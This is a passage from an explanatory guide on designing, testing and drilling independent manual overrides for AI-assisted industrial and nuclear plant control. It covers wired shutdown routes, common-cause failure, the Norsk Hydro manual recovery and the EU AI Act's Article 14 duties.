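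Running the AI on a server at the plant means it no longer depends on the internet connection, though it still depends on the plant network and the server. Some designs use both a remote model and a local one. If the telescope system *JW-ASTClaw* loses its remote model, it is designed to switch to a smaller local model, then to fixed rules, then to manual observation. The developers hadn't yet measured how well the local model performed on the telescope's own hardware. In a plant, a second AI also gives the operator one more mode to recognise in an emergency. Switching directly to the regulatory loops would be easier to understand and test.

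An AI inside the controller, like Yokogawa's new control block, has no network between its calculation and the controller's output, so the watchdog has to check that the block is still completing its calculations. The backup PID block should track the current valve opening so that it can take over without a jump. If the whole controller fails, both blocks stop, and the valve has to go to a safe position without them.

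If only the operator's link fails, an AI in the controller keeps running the reactor, and a timer that monitors only the AI detects nothing wrong. The controller could have a second timer for signals from the operator stations. If none arrived for a minute, the controller would switch the reactor to the PID block at a stored setpoint. An operator with a dark screen would then at least know what was controlling the reactor and its target temperature.

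## Which physical routes still work when the control system fails?

The automatic fallback can hold the reactor at 80 °C only while the controller, thermometer and cooling valve all work. When one fails, or the operator no longer trusts her screen, she needs an independent channel, which is a route for seeing or acting on the plant that shares no failure point with the normal route. Most plants have several routes that look independent, but some depend on the equipment that has just failed.

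### From the hand to the valve

The simplest emergency shutdown button is a switch in a loop of wire, with no screen, network or software in the path. Current in the loop powers an electromagnet that holds open a small valve, called a solenoid valve, next to the reactor's feed valve. While the current flows, compressed air passes through the solenoid valve and holds the feed valve open against a spring. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, so the air escapes and the spring shuts the feed valve. A second solenoid valve on the same loop releases the air from the cooling valve, which a spring then opens.

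Engineers call this wiring de-energise-to-trip, because losing power has the same effect as pressing the button. A cut cable shuts the reactor down instead of disabling the button, but a loose connection can also stop a healthy plant. The US offshore rule *§ 250.855 Emergency shutdown (ESD) system*, published in the eCFR, the online federal regulations, requires this wiring for electronic shutdown stations and requires any manual shutdown valves to open quickly. Opening a manual valve typically releases the air that holds a platform's shutdown valves open, so it works without electricity.

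The AI may still be sending commands when the operator presses the button. If the solenoid valve sits between the feed valve and the device that positions it, pressing the button stops air from reaching the feed valve, whatever opening the AI has set.

The manual SIS button often sends a signal to the SIS's own computer, which runs its program and then cuts the current to the solenoid valves. This route still works if the DCS fails, but not if the SIS computer does. Havtil's *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system*, a rule from Norway's offshore safety regulator, therefore requires that control-centre staff be able to make the facility safe without the programmable parts of the system. IEC 61511, the international standard for SISs in the process industries, has a similar default, although a plant can depart from it in its own safety specification. For nuclear plants, NRC's *Branch Technical Position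 7-19* (2024) advises reviewers to check that manual controls connect downstream of any equipment the same fault could disable.

One button on the reactor could use both paths. One pair of contacts would cut the current to the solenoid valves, and a second would signal the SIS computer to record the trip and keep the reactor shut down until someone resets it.

A backup panel gives the operator more choice than a single button. The control room of Westinghouse's AP1000 nuclear plant has a minimal set of dedicated switches and indicators on a primary and a secondary safety panel, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). There is good reason to keep the set small, since under an engineering criterion the NRC catalogued in 1979, manual protection should need few separate actions and depend on a minimum of equipment. For the reactor, a switch to close the feed, another to open the cooling and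 a separately wired thermometer might be enough.

Out in the plant, a technician can turn a handwheel that moves a valve through a metal stem, without power. A pump's local stop button may break the motor's circuit or only send a request to the DCS, and the two types can look identical. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy Petro Solutions, recommends giving operators direct access to the circuit breaker. Many pumps also have a local/remote switch. If it is wired into the motor circuit, turning it to "local" blocks every command from the control system, including the AI's.

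A fire may force the operator to leave the control room. US nuclear design criteria, published in the eCFR, require equipment outside the control room that can promptly bring the reactor to hot shutdown and keep it safe in that state. In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot. The equipment must also make a later cold shutdown possible. It needs a transfer switch that disconnects the control-room wiring, because damaged cables there could send false commands. Offshore, Havtil requires buttons or other triggers at strategic locations around the facility.

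Workers in the field also depend on a voice link. Internet telephones on the plant network fail when it does, and a radio repeater may share the control room's power supply. Hand-held radios that connect directly to each other need only their own batteries, though steel and concrete shorten their range. Some sites have sound-powered telephones, in which the speaker's voice generates the current. BlackBerry's *Why OT Isolation Planning Needs Communications Continuity* sensibly recommends confirming contact paths that don't rely on the plant's networks, though it also promotes the company's own products.

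### Seeing the reactor without the screen

The operator also needs a reliable reading to know when to use these controls. A dial thermometer contains a metal strip that bends as it warms, and an ordinary pressure gauge contains a curved tube that straightens as the pressure rises. Neither needs power, but somebody has to read them on site and report back. A separately wired indicator shows the reading in the control room, using its own sensor, cable, power supply and meter.

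Showing the SIS's measurements on the DCS screen doesn't replace a hardwired indicator. Pearson (1992) described how communication between the SIS and the DCS let operators see the state of the SIS on their usual displays. This is convenient, but if those displays fail during an upset, the operator can't tell whether the SIS has tripped. A lamp wired to a switch on the feed valve could show her that the valve has closed.

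Pearson also warned that technicians could introduce errors by remotely changing the range of a "smart" transmitter, the device that sends a sensor's reading. Suppose the SIS's temperature transmitter covers 0–150 °C, and someone changes it to 0–200 °C without changing the SIS to match. The SIS would then receive three-quarters of the true temperature. When the reactor reached the trip point of 95 °C, the SIS would read 71 °C, and it wouldn't trip until the reactor reached about 127 °C. Many transmitters have an internal switch that blocks such changes, and a comparison with the local thermometer would reveal the error.

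### A test for independence

Engineers can test whether two routes are independent by listing everything the first one needs and checking whether losing any item would also disable the second. HSE's *Control systems* lists the human interface, the plant interface, logic, utilities, environment and management systems as elements that control systems may share. For an override, the items to check are power, network, sensors, software, valves, location and people.

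Some control rooms have an "emergency stop" on the DCS screen. When the operator touches it, her workstation sends a message over the network to a controller, which closes the feed valve. The AI layer sends its setpoints over the same network to the same controller. The table compares this stop with a wired button and with a technician who closes a separate hand valve on the feed line.

| Possible failure | Stop on the DCS screen | Wired button | Hand valve |
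|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Fails with the DCS supply | Loss of its supply trips the reactor | Needs none |
| Network | Fails | Still works | Still works if the radio doesn't use the network |
| Sensors | Works, but a false 80 °C gives her no reason to use it | The same, unless she has a separate indicator | The technician can read a local gauge |
| Software | Fails if the workstation or controller freezes | None in the path | None in the path |
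| Valves | Fails if the feed valve sticks | Fails if it closes the same valve | Uses a different valve |
| Location | Lost if she has to leave the control room | The same, unless there are buttons elsewhere | Lost if the reactor area is unsafe |
| People | Depends on her | Depends on her | Depends on her and the technician |

The screen stop is useful when the AI makes a bad decision and everything else works. It isn't an independent channel, and labelling it "emergency stop" could lead an operator to press it repeatedly on a frozen workstation. "Stop AI" would be a more accurate label if that is all it does. The wired button should be within reach of the same chair.

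The wired button also fails if it closes the same feed valve as the DCS and that valve has jammed. The operator then needs the hand valve. The SIS in this example has its own shut-off valve, so wiring the button to that valve avoids the problem.

Some shared dependencies don't appear on a plant drawing. *Your VLAN Isn’t an Air Gap*, from the network security vendor Check Point, lists directory services, name services, clock synchronisation, backups and shared hypervisors (software that runs several virtual computers on one machine). A backup workstation may have its own screen and cable but still check passwords with the plant's directory server, so the operator can't log in if that server is unreachable. Two seemingly separate servers may also be virtual computers on the same physical machine.

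### Why two channels may be little better than one

Suppose two ways of stopping the reactor each fail once in 100 uses. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a power supply that both routes need. If *p* is the chance that one route fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is about

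*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or roughly once in 1,000 uses. That is more than ten times as often as if their failures were independent.

The next table adds a third route that also fails once in 100 uses. It assumes that a shared cause disables every route at once.

| Failures with a shared cause | Two routes both fail | Three routes all fail |
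|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 | About 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of the failures affect all the routes at once, adding a third route hardly helps. Finding the power supply the routes have in common and replacing it with two separate ones would help more.

These averages can still overstate how reliable the screen stop is. The operator is most likely to need a second route after a fault, which may also have disabled the first route. If the network has failed, the screen stop fails every time, and the pair is only as reliable as the wired button, which fails once in 100 uses.

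Engineers also rarely know the shared fraction for software. The NRC says traditional design analysis can't predict how likely a hidden defect is to disable several digital systems at once. Applicants can instead assume the failure happens and analyse whether the plant copes. The NRC now accepts risk estimates as well. It doesn't consider a shared failure significant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release. The estimate still depends on how likely the shared failure is, so the applicant has to assume a likelihood and defend it.

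### How much credit an operator's response can earn

IEC 61511 requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough from the SIS that its failures don't compromise the SIS, unless the plant also builds the control system to the SIS standard. The standard also limits how much protection a plant can claim from the ordinary control system, expressed as a risk reduction factor. A factor of ten means the protection fails at most one in ten times it is needed.

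A highly managed alarm and the operator's response to it can count as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. If a larger reduction is claimed, HSE treats the alarm as part of a safety instrumented system (SIS), so IEC 61511 applies to the sensor, the alarm, the operator's action and the equipment the operator uses. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* likewise requires such a function to meet at least SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, with an average failure rate below one in ten, including failures by the operator.

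Even a risk reduction factor of ten is hard to reach. Suppose the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, which is the usual assumption, while the sensor and alarm fail 2% of the time and the valve 1%. The whole function then works 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 87% of the time, so it fails about 13% of the time and the factor is slightly below eight. To reach ten with the same equipment, the operator would have to fail no more than about 7% of the time, which is less likely during an alarm flood.

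Plants can also count the same equipment twice when they estimate risk reduction. In a case from ISA (2016), a hazard starts outside the basic control system. Engineers claim that the control system reduces the risk by a factor of ten, and that an alarm with its own sensors, also connected to the control system, reduces it by another ten. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 100. But if both depend on a controller that is unavailable 2% of the time, they fail together at least 2% of the time, so the combined factor can't exceed 50.

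Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* says that IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction credited to the control system to a factor of ten and lets a plant count at most two items from that system per accident scenario. If the control system caused the upset, that normally counts as one of the two. An AI that runs inside the DCS would most naturally count as part of the control system. If the AI overheated a reactor, the plant could then claim credit for at most one other protection in the DCS, which might be the operator's alarm.

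A hot standby, a second controller that takes over when the first fails, doesn't make the two claims independent. Ed Marszal of Kenexis says this arrangement isn't redundancy. The standby usually runs the same program, so one software fault can stop both controllers, much as one stalled program disabled both of FirstEnergy's servers.

### Manual controls in nuclear plants

US nuclear rules separate protection from control more strictly. The design criteria in the eCFR require the protection system to keep working if any single component it shares with the control system fails, and to go to a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or is disconnected. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's early guide *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* addressed failures in the manual route, the automatic route, and the parts they share.

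Digital protection systems added the risk that one software defect would disable every copy of the system. Current NRC policy therefore calls for main control room displays and manual controls that the same defect is unlikely to affect. They must cover the plant's critical safety functions, such as stopping the chain reaction, removing heat from the core and isolating the containment building. A single switch should start a whole function, so the operator doesn't have to set each pump and valve separately.

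These controls can be hardwired, or they can run on a digital panel that is different enough from the main system. An applicant may also propose another approach that is equally safe. Hardwired controls are easier to check, because an engineer can trace a wire from the switch to the pump but can't easily show that two programs have no defect in common.

If a plant relies on a manual action to make up for a failed digital system, the NRC expects evidence that operators can carry it out reliably and in time. The equipment must also be accessible under accident conditions, so installing a button is not enough. A chemical plant could apply this standard to an AI override by asking operators to stop a simulated reactor while every DCS screen is frozen.

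### Running the plant as an island

Sometimes staff need to cut the plant off from other networks while it keeps running. IEC 62443, a family of cybersecurity standards for industrial control systems, calls this island mode. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-5*, a compliance table from an open-source software project, lists it as an enhancement to boundary protection in network devices. A firewall with this capability can block all traffic into and out of a group of equipment while the devices inside keep communicating with each other. The next enhancement, "fail close", applies the same block if the boundary device fails.

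Where engineers draw the island-mode boundary determines who can still control the plant once it is isolated. An operator in a control room inside the boundary keeps her screens and loses only outside connections, but one in a remote operations centre is cut off along with any attacker. A cloud AI is also outside the boundary, so isolating the plant starts the fallback described in the previous section. Staff who isolate a plant deliberately can avoid a sudden handover by switching to the regulatory loops first.

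Unplugging a network cable isolates a plant without depending on a firewall's software. In *Advice for isolating vital systems*, Waterfall Security, which sells isolation equipment, quotes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, as ranking physical isolation the most effective protection. The directorate also warns that isolation triggers manual processes and interrupts communication between systems, and it advises organisations to work through the effects with partners such as other utilities and dispatch operators. A plant that has never run disconnected may find that its controllers relied on the cable for their clock signal, or its operators for their passwords.

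Malware can still get into an isolated plant. Staff may start carrying data in on memory sticks, and Check Point points out that the stations that scan those sticks for malware stop receiving updates once the plant is isolated.

### When the safety system is compromised

In 2017, attackers infected the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware now known as Triton. Some safety controllers went into a safe state and shut down the process, which led to an investigation that uncovered the malware. ISA's *The Impact of Safety Instrumented System Isolation* describes Triton as the first publicly known malware aimed at an SIS. According to the article, the attackers exploited a lack of clear standards for dividing industrial networks and enforcing the boundaries.

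The known effect was an unwanted shutdown, but a compromised SIS might also fail to trip a plant that needs it. Suppose the reactor's operator is busy with an alarm flood and relies on the SIS to trip the reactor at minute 14, but it doesn't. She has to cut the feed by minute 16 to prevent a burst, so she has two minutes to notice the failure and press the button. If the button only sends a signal to the SIS computer, pressing it may not cut the feed.

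A button wired to bypass the control computer would still work. So would a mechanical relief valve, which opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, provided the valve is large enough for a runaway reaction. Plants can also put the safety instrumented system (SIS) on its own network and use a physical key to block changes to its program. An AI layer might reasonably read data from the SIS, but giving it permission to change the SIS would let one fault or intruder disable both the normal controls and the last automatic protection.

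### A shutdown has its own hazards

Immediately after a nuclear reactor's chain reaction stops, radioactive decay in the fuel produces roughly 6% of full power. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts must then remove about 180 megawatts of heat. The design criteria in the eCFR therefore require a system that can remove this heat even after a single failure and with either the on-site or the off-site power supply unavailable.

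Some chemical reactors need their stirrers to keep running after a shutdown. If the stirrer stops, unreacted material can collect in one part of the vessel and react all at once when stirring resumes. A button that cuts power to everything may therefore be more dangerous than one that closes the feed and leaves the stirrer and cooling pump running.

Hawaii Administrative Rules' *Compressor stations* requires an emergency shutdown system to block gas out of the station and release the gas in its pipes where it won't create a hazard. The rule exempts emergency lighting from the electrical shutdown because people may need it to evacuate.

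Tripping several units together can overload equipment they share. Suppose each of the eight units on the reactor's cooling-water supply sends 50 tonnes of gas an hour to the same flare when it trips. If the flare can burn 250 tonnes an hour, it can handle five units at once, but all eight would send it 400. Engineers can enlarge the flare, or divide the shutdown into levels so that one button stops the reactor and another stops the whole site. They can also stagger the release of gas if the units can safely wait.

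An accidental shutdown exposes the plant to the same hazards for no benefit. A hinged cover over the button prevents most accidental presses and delays the operator by only a second. The NRC asks applicants to analyse unintended actions by digital systems as well as failures to act, and notes that some equipment has more than one safe state. For example, the reactor's cooling valve is safest open during a runaway reaction, but it should be shut if the jacket has split and water is leaking into a reactant that reacts with it.

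### Controls that are out of reach or no longer work

The technician in the earlier examples needs 8 minutes to reach the reactor, and the operator has 10 minutes after the alarm to get the feed cut. If a gas leak blocks the direct path and the detour adds 3 minutes, he arrives a minute too late. Even if he gets there, he will be standing beside a vessel that might burst.

Engineers can move the manual control to a place the operator can reach quickly and safely. A hand valve on the feed line outside the danger area, two minutes from the control building, leaves eight minutes to spare. A shaft through a protective wall can connect a handwheel on one side to a valve on the other. If the plant can't provide a safe route, it shouldn't count field action as protection for that reactor. The plant also needs enough staff that someone is free to go.

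Equipment that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. A valve may stick after years in one position, and a radio battery may no longer hold a charge. If hidden faults develop at a rate of *λ* per year and staff test the equipment every *T* years, the average chance that it won't work when needed is about *λT*/2, as long as the result is small. For a valve with *λ* = 0.02, the chance is 1 in 100 with yearly tests, the figure used in the common-cause calculation, and 1 in 20 with a test every five years.

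A full valve test may require a shutdown, so some plants move the valve only partway while the process runs. This can reveal a stuck valve, but it doesn't prove that the valve will close tightly. The eCFR criteria require nuclear protection systems to allow testing while the reactor operates, with each channel tested independently.

Testing can create a shared failure. If one technician uses the same faulty calibrator on the DCS thermometer and the backup indicator, both will be wrong by the same amount and will agree with each other. Two technicians who use different instruments in different weeks are less likely to make the same mistake. Planned maintenance shutdowns are a chance to test the whole route from the button to the valve. The operator can stop the reactor with the wired button instead of the screen, and a technician can check that the feed valve has closed.

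## Which procedures, drills and rules keep the override usable?

A plant can have a tested button wired straight to the feed valve and still lose the reactor because the operator waits for permission to press it. Managers can decide in advance whether operators need permission, when to switch the AI off, who does what in an upset and how many people the plant needs if the screens fail. The crew then has to practise until they can carry out those decisions under pressure.

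### Why a trigger needs less judgement than a duty to supervise

Suppose the procedure tells the operator to "supervise the AI and intervene when necessary". During an alarm flood, she loses the level reading for a drum that holds liquid under high-pressure gas. If the liquid runs out, the gas will rush through the drain into a tank that can't withstand the pressure. Without the reading, she can't tell whether the level is falling, yet she has to work out whether the AI is still managing it sensibly, how long she can wait and whether the danger justifies a trip.

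With a preset trigger, such as "trip if the level is unknown for 2 minutes", the operator only has to notice the missing reading and watch a clock, because engineers have made the other judgements in advance. In the worst case, the drum would run empty 6 minutes after she loses the reading. Closing the drain takes 1 minute, and the engineers allow another 2 in case other alarms distract her. That leaves 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 minutes, so a 2-minute trigger leaves 1 minute spare.

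The procedure also needs to define "unknown", because a frozen display still shows a number. It might define the level as unknown if the control system marks the reading as bad, the reading hasn't changed at all for a minute, or two instruments differ by more than 10 percentage points.

A rule this simple could often run in the SIS without the operator, and it should where the SIS has its own level sensor. But some triggers depend on information only people have, such as a technician's report of a leaking flange.

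Triggers also cause needless trips. If the drum's level signal fails for more than two minutes four times a year, the plant pays for four shutdowns, and its managers will soon want a longer limit. A second gauge with its own cable is a better solution, because the operator would still know the level.

The evidence for trigger rules comes more from accidents than from experiments. The operators at Browns Ferry followed one when both pumps stopped. At Milford Haven, a rule to shut down if the flare drum's high-level alarm stayed on for 5 minutes would have left about 20 minutes before the explosion, if somebody had noticed the alarm among all the others.

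### When to switch the AI off, and who may trip the plant

The limits in this table are invented, but a plant could write its own in the same form.

| What the operator sees | What she does without asking |
|---|---|
| The AI's newest reading is more than a minute old | Switches the AI off |
| The plant has missed two of the AI's predictions in ten minutes | Switches the AI off |
| The drum level is unknown for 2 minutes | Trips the unit |
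| No source gives a reactor temperature for 1 minute | Trips the reactor |

During an alarm flood, a plant could limit the AI to easily reversed actions and switch it off only when there is evidence that it is wrong or working from old data. Switching it off at the start of every flood would give the operator one less thing to follow, but it could also discard useful help, because most of the AI agents in the *OperAItor* simulations prevented more than half of the plant stoppages.

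The operator also needs clear authority to trip the plant. Suppose a burst would do 500 times as much harm as a needless trip, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) trips the plant in time in 99 out of 100 runaways. If the reactor is running away and the operator waits, the average harm is 0.99 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.99 times that of a trip. Tripping now therefore does less expected harm if the chance of a runaway is above 1 in 5.99, or about 17%. Without an SIS, the threshold would be 0.2%.

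Nobody can do this calculation in an alarm flood. An operator may also give too much weight to the cost of a trip because she will have to explain it the next morning. Managers should therefore do it beforehand and state in writing that any control-room operator may trip the plant without asking and will not be punished if the trip proves unnecessary. An operator who needs three minutes to reach a supervisor has used most of the four minutes she had to avoid an SIS trip. Restarting can wait until a second person agrees.

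### How many people does a takeover need?

Two operators can divide the work of an upset by task or share all of it. Suppose manual control takes half of one person's time and each alarm takes 49 seconds. Under the 80% workload ceiling, an operator who does all the manual control can also handle 3.7 alarms in ten minutes, and her colleague can handle 9.8. If they share the manual control equally, each can handle 6.7, so the pair can handle about 13.5 alarms either way.

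Dividing the work by task lets the person at the valve work with fewer interruptions and makes clear who is answering the radio, but it doesn't add capacity. The crew should agree on the split before the shift, including who watches the AI.

If the screens fail, the plant needs technicians to read gauges at the units. Suppose a technician takes four minutes to walk to a unit, read its gauges and radio the results, and each unit needs a reading every ten minutes. One technician can cover two units, so eight units need four technicians. A night shift with only two technicians can keep four units running, and the procedure should specify which four to shut down.

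Outside help may be slow to arrive. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that in a crisis, companies will compete for the same vendors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals. A plant that normally relies on remote support from its AI vendor should check whether the contract obliges the vendor to send someone.

### Norsk Hydro's return to manual operation

On 19 March 2019, attackers locked computer files throughout Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, and demanded a ransom. The company shut down its network and servers and refused to pay. *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an article from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), explains that most factories could keep working at first because their production equipment wasn't directly connected to the company's office systems. But they had lost their order books and customer lists, and couldn't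 continue for long without them.

Production lines stopped at some of Hydro's 170 plants while others switched to manual procedures, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. Hydro had automated some machines so thoroughly that no current employee had run them by hand, and retired employees came back to help. Halvor Molland, a senior vice president, told the regulator that the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and had learned that it made sense to restore some manual controls.

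The work took far more labour than usual. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how salespeople at one plant put on safety gear and carried paper orders to the machines. Molland compared the experience to throwing away every computer and phone and trying to keep going for six to eight weeks. None of these accounts totals the extra hours.

The business that makes extruded aluminium parts suffered most. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the business's output fell by half before recovering. The table combines that report with Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019), *Update on cyber attack April 12* and second-quarter results.

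| Period in 2019 | Extrusion business | Estimated cost to the company (million kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| First week after the attack | Output down by as much as 50% | 300–350 |
| Whole first quarter | Sales of 333,000 tonnes, against 362,000 a year earlier | 400–450 |
| 5 April | Output around 90% of normal in three divisions, 75% in the fourth | |
| 12 April | Value creation at 85–90% | |
| Second quarter | Operations largely normal by the end | 250–300 |

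Hydro had already planned to sell somewhat less in the first quarter, so the attack accounts for only part of that fall. Hydro later put the total cost at around 800 million kroner. About two-fifths of that came in the first week, when staff were still working out how to operate without computers. The company's other businesses produced close to normal amounts, but with labour-intensive workarounds. More than three weeks after the attack, its primary-metal and rolled-products businesses still relied more than usual on manual operation.

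Hydro's experience shows that people can run heavy industry by hand for weeks if somebody still knows how. It is weaker evidence that they can take over suddenly, because the attackers hit office computers and most staff had hours or days to adjust. A retired operator can't reach the plant in the 4 minutes the reactor's operator has to avoid a trip. Hydro had also practised for a cyberattack and written detailed plans, but it hadn't imagined one that would hit nearly all its businesses in every country where it operated at once.

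### Instructions on paper and practice by hand

One Hydro plant, at Lichtervelde in Belgium, worked almost normally throughout. Its sales manager distrusted the computer system, so every Monday he printed all the orders and put them in a ring binder. Elsewhere, staff searched wastepaper baskets for customer details, and head office had to write its first warning notice by hand because nobody could use a printer.

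A process plant needs a similar binder for its overrides. The reactor's page could list the triggers, the fallback setpoint of 80 °C, the location of the wired button, the hand valve's number and photograph, and the radio channels. It should give fixed values instead of telling the operator to restore the previous ones, which the AI may have changed that morning. Staff have to replace the page whenever the equipment or the AI's permissions change. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a secure paper copy of the plan for isolating a plant's networks, with trigger criteria for each step.

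Operators also need regular practice without the AI because, as Bainbridge argued, long periods of automatic running erode their skill. If each of five crews worked one 12-hour shift a quarter with the AI off, that would be 20 of the year's 730 shifts, or 2.7%. An AI that normally cuts steam use by 10% would still cut it by about 9.7% on average over the year.

On those shifts the regulatory loops still adjust most of the valves, so operators need separate practice at setting valves by hand. They can do this in the real plant on slow loops, where mistakes are easy to correct, and on a simulator for the reactor. The right interval between practice sessions is uncertain, but a plant could find it by testing crews at different times after their last practice.

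Some outages may last much longer than a shift. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, the US agency CISA is asking companies, through its CI Fortify initiative, to prepare to run safely for weeks to months while cut off from other networks. The law firm Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* says CISA wants staff to document the switch to manual operation and practise it in drills.

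### A fifteen-minute drill

This invented drill uses the drum from the trigger example, run on a simulator connected to a copy of the plant's AI. A compressor draws gas from the top of the drum, and a regulatory loop adjusts the drain to hold the liquid level at a setpoint of 50%, which the AI can change.

The crew has two control-room operators and two technicians. The technicians walk to the real drum, where an instructor shows them a card with the simulated gauge reading. Unlike the operators in the ethylene experiment, the crew knows there will be a drill that day but not which fault to expect.

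| Minute | What happens | What a prepared crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The compressor trips. Pressure rises, more vapour condenses and the drum begins to fill. | One operator watches the drum, and the other looks for the first alarm. |
| 1 | Twenty alarms arrive within a minute. The AI sensibly lowers the level setpoint to 40%. | The first operator sees the change and leaves it alone. |
| 3 | The instructor slows the network, so readings reach the screens and the AI 90 seconds late. | Somebody notices the age of the data. |
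| 4 | The real level is falling, but the AI still sees it near its peak and lowers the setpoint to 25%. | The first operator switches the AI off, and the loop returns to 50%. |
| 5 | The main radio channel fails. | The second operator uses the backup channel to send a technician to the drum's gauge. |
| 7 | The level reading disappears. | The crew starts the two-minute clock and asks the technician for a reading. |
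| 9 | The two minutes run out. | If the technician has reported a level, he keeps reading the gauge. Otherwise the crew trips the unit with the wired button. |
| 11 | The network recovers and the AI is ready to reconnect. | The crew leaves it off. |
| 15 | The drill ends. | A technician confirms that the valves are where the crew expects. |

The slow network is the hardest part to detect because the AI's messages keep arriving. The drill assumes that the controllers' check on the age of the data is missing or has failed.

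In some runs, the instructor should keep the network working and let the AI handle the drum correctly, so that crews don't learn to switch the AI off whenever alarms start.

### What to measure

Suppose the simulated drum would run empty at minute 9 if nobody stopped the AI, and the loop needs 2 minutes to recover the level. The crew then has to switch the AI off by minute 7, which is 4 minutes after the network slows. Crews that take 1 minute and 3 minutes 50 seconds would both pass, but the second would have only 10 seconds to spare, so the plant should record each crew's time as well as whether it passed.

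| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the network slowing until somebody mentions the old data |
| Time to switch the AI off | From the network slowing until the controllers reject the AI's commands |
| Wrong actions | Changes based on old readings, trips of the wrong unit, reconnecting the AI too early |
| Needless switch-offs | Runs in which the crew stops an AI that is working correctly |
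| Reaching the field crew | Time to the first radio reply, and to the first gauge reading |
| Use of the trigger | Time between the two-minute limit and the trip |

Instructors should measure these times from recordings and ask their questions afterwards, because some participants in the formaldehyde experiment found it intrusive to be questioned during an upset.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a crew is reliable. A crew that responds correctly nine times in ten, the usual assumption in risk assessments, would pass ten drills in a row about 35% of the time, and a worse crew could also pass them by luck. To be 95% confident that the success rate is above 90%, a plant needs 29 successes without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Five crews that each do two drills a year would take about three years to complete that many. The result would apply only to upsets like the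 ones they practised.

### What official guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners is the closest thing to official advice on overriding a plant's AI. The agencies want companies to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, and to add the AI's failure states and the steps for bypassing or replacing it to their existing safety and incident procedures. They also advise limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They warn that staff can lose manual skills, and argue that being involved in these decisions also keeps them in practice for emergencies.

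All of this guidance is voluntary, including the agencies' advice against letting language models make safety decisions. The agencies tell companies to test an AI for delay before connecting it, but specify no maximum delay and no test for an alarm flood or a lost link. They also point out that international AI standards mostly address office computing, so a plant can't simply buy a product certified to a suitable override standard.

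Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers the connections themselves in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 with many of the same partners. Under these principles, companies should consider whether operations can continue manually if a link slows or fails, and whether they have "a clear and tested procedure for manual intervention". For each new connection, they should also name a senior person responsible for its risks. The NCSC calls the principles goals, not minimum requirements.

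It also recommends that monitoring and analytics systems have no direct control over equipment, so an AI that a company buys to analyse plant data shouldn't be able to change setpoints. Another recommendation is that companies regularly test a plan for isolating the plant. A one-way hardware link that carries readings out may be able to stay connected during isolation. A remote control room could then still see the reactor's readings, but it would need people on site to act.

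The Australian Signals Directorate's July 2026 guidance advises companies to periodically test the isolation of all their vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency. The guidance covers only cutting network connections, so a plant has to write its own triggers for stopping an AI or tripping a unit.

### What the EU AI Act will require, and of whom

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will legally require some form of override for high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). The supplier must build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both.

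The article sets no time limit and doesn't mention alarm floods or lost network links. It also concerns the state of the AI system, and stopping the AI safely may still leave the reactor overheating, so the plant needs its own rule for what happens after the AI stops.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved their start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

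Many industrial plants will fall outside the critical-infrastructure rules even then. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for coverage. The AI must be a safety component. It must help manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And a government must have designated the company using it as a critical entity. Refineries and chemical plants aren't among these sectors, so these rules wouldn't cover the AI on the hypothetical reactor, however dangerous its mistakes might be.

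A second route covers AI safety components in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products that Article 14 doesn't directly cover.

Whether an AI counts as a safety component can depend on fine distinctions. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which accompanies the draft guidelines, gives examples.

| AI system | Safety component? | Reason |
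|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It performs a safety function |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Outage warnings for a grid control centre | No | They are one precaution among several |
| Demand forecasts for optimising a grid | No | Other equipment handles safety |
| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | No | The existing safety systems work independently |

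The second and third examples are hard to tell apart because both give control-room staff information for a decision. An AI that diagnoses faults during an alarm flood could plausibly be grouped with either.

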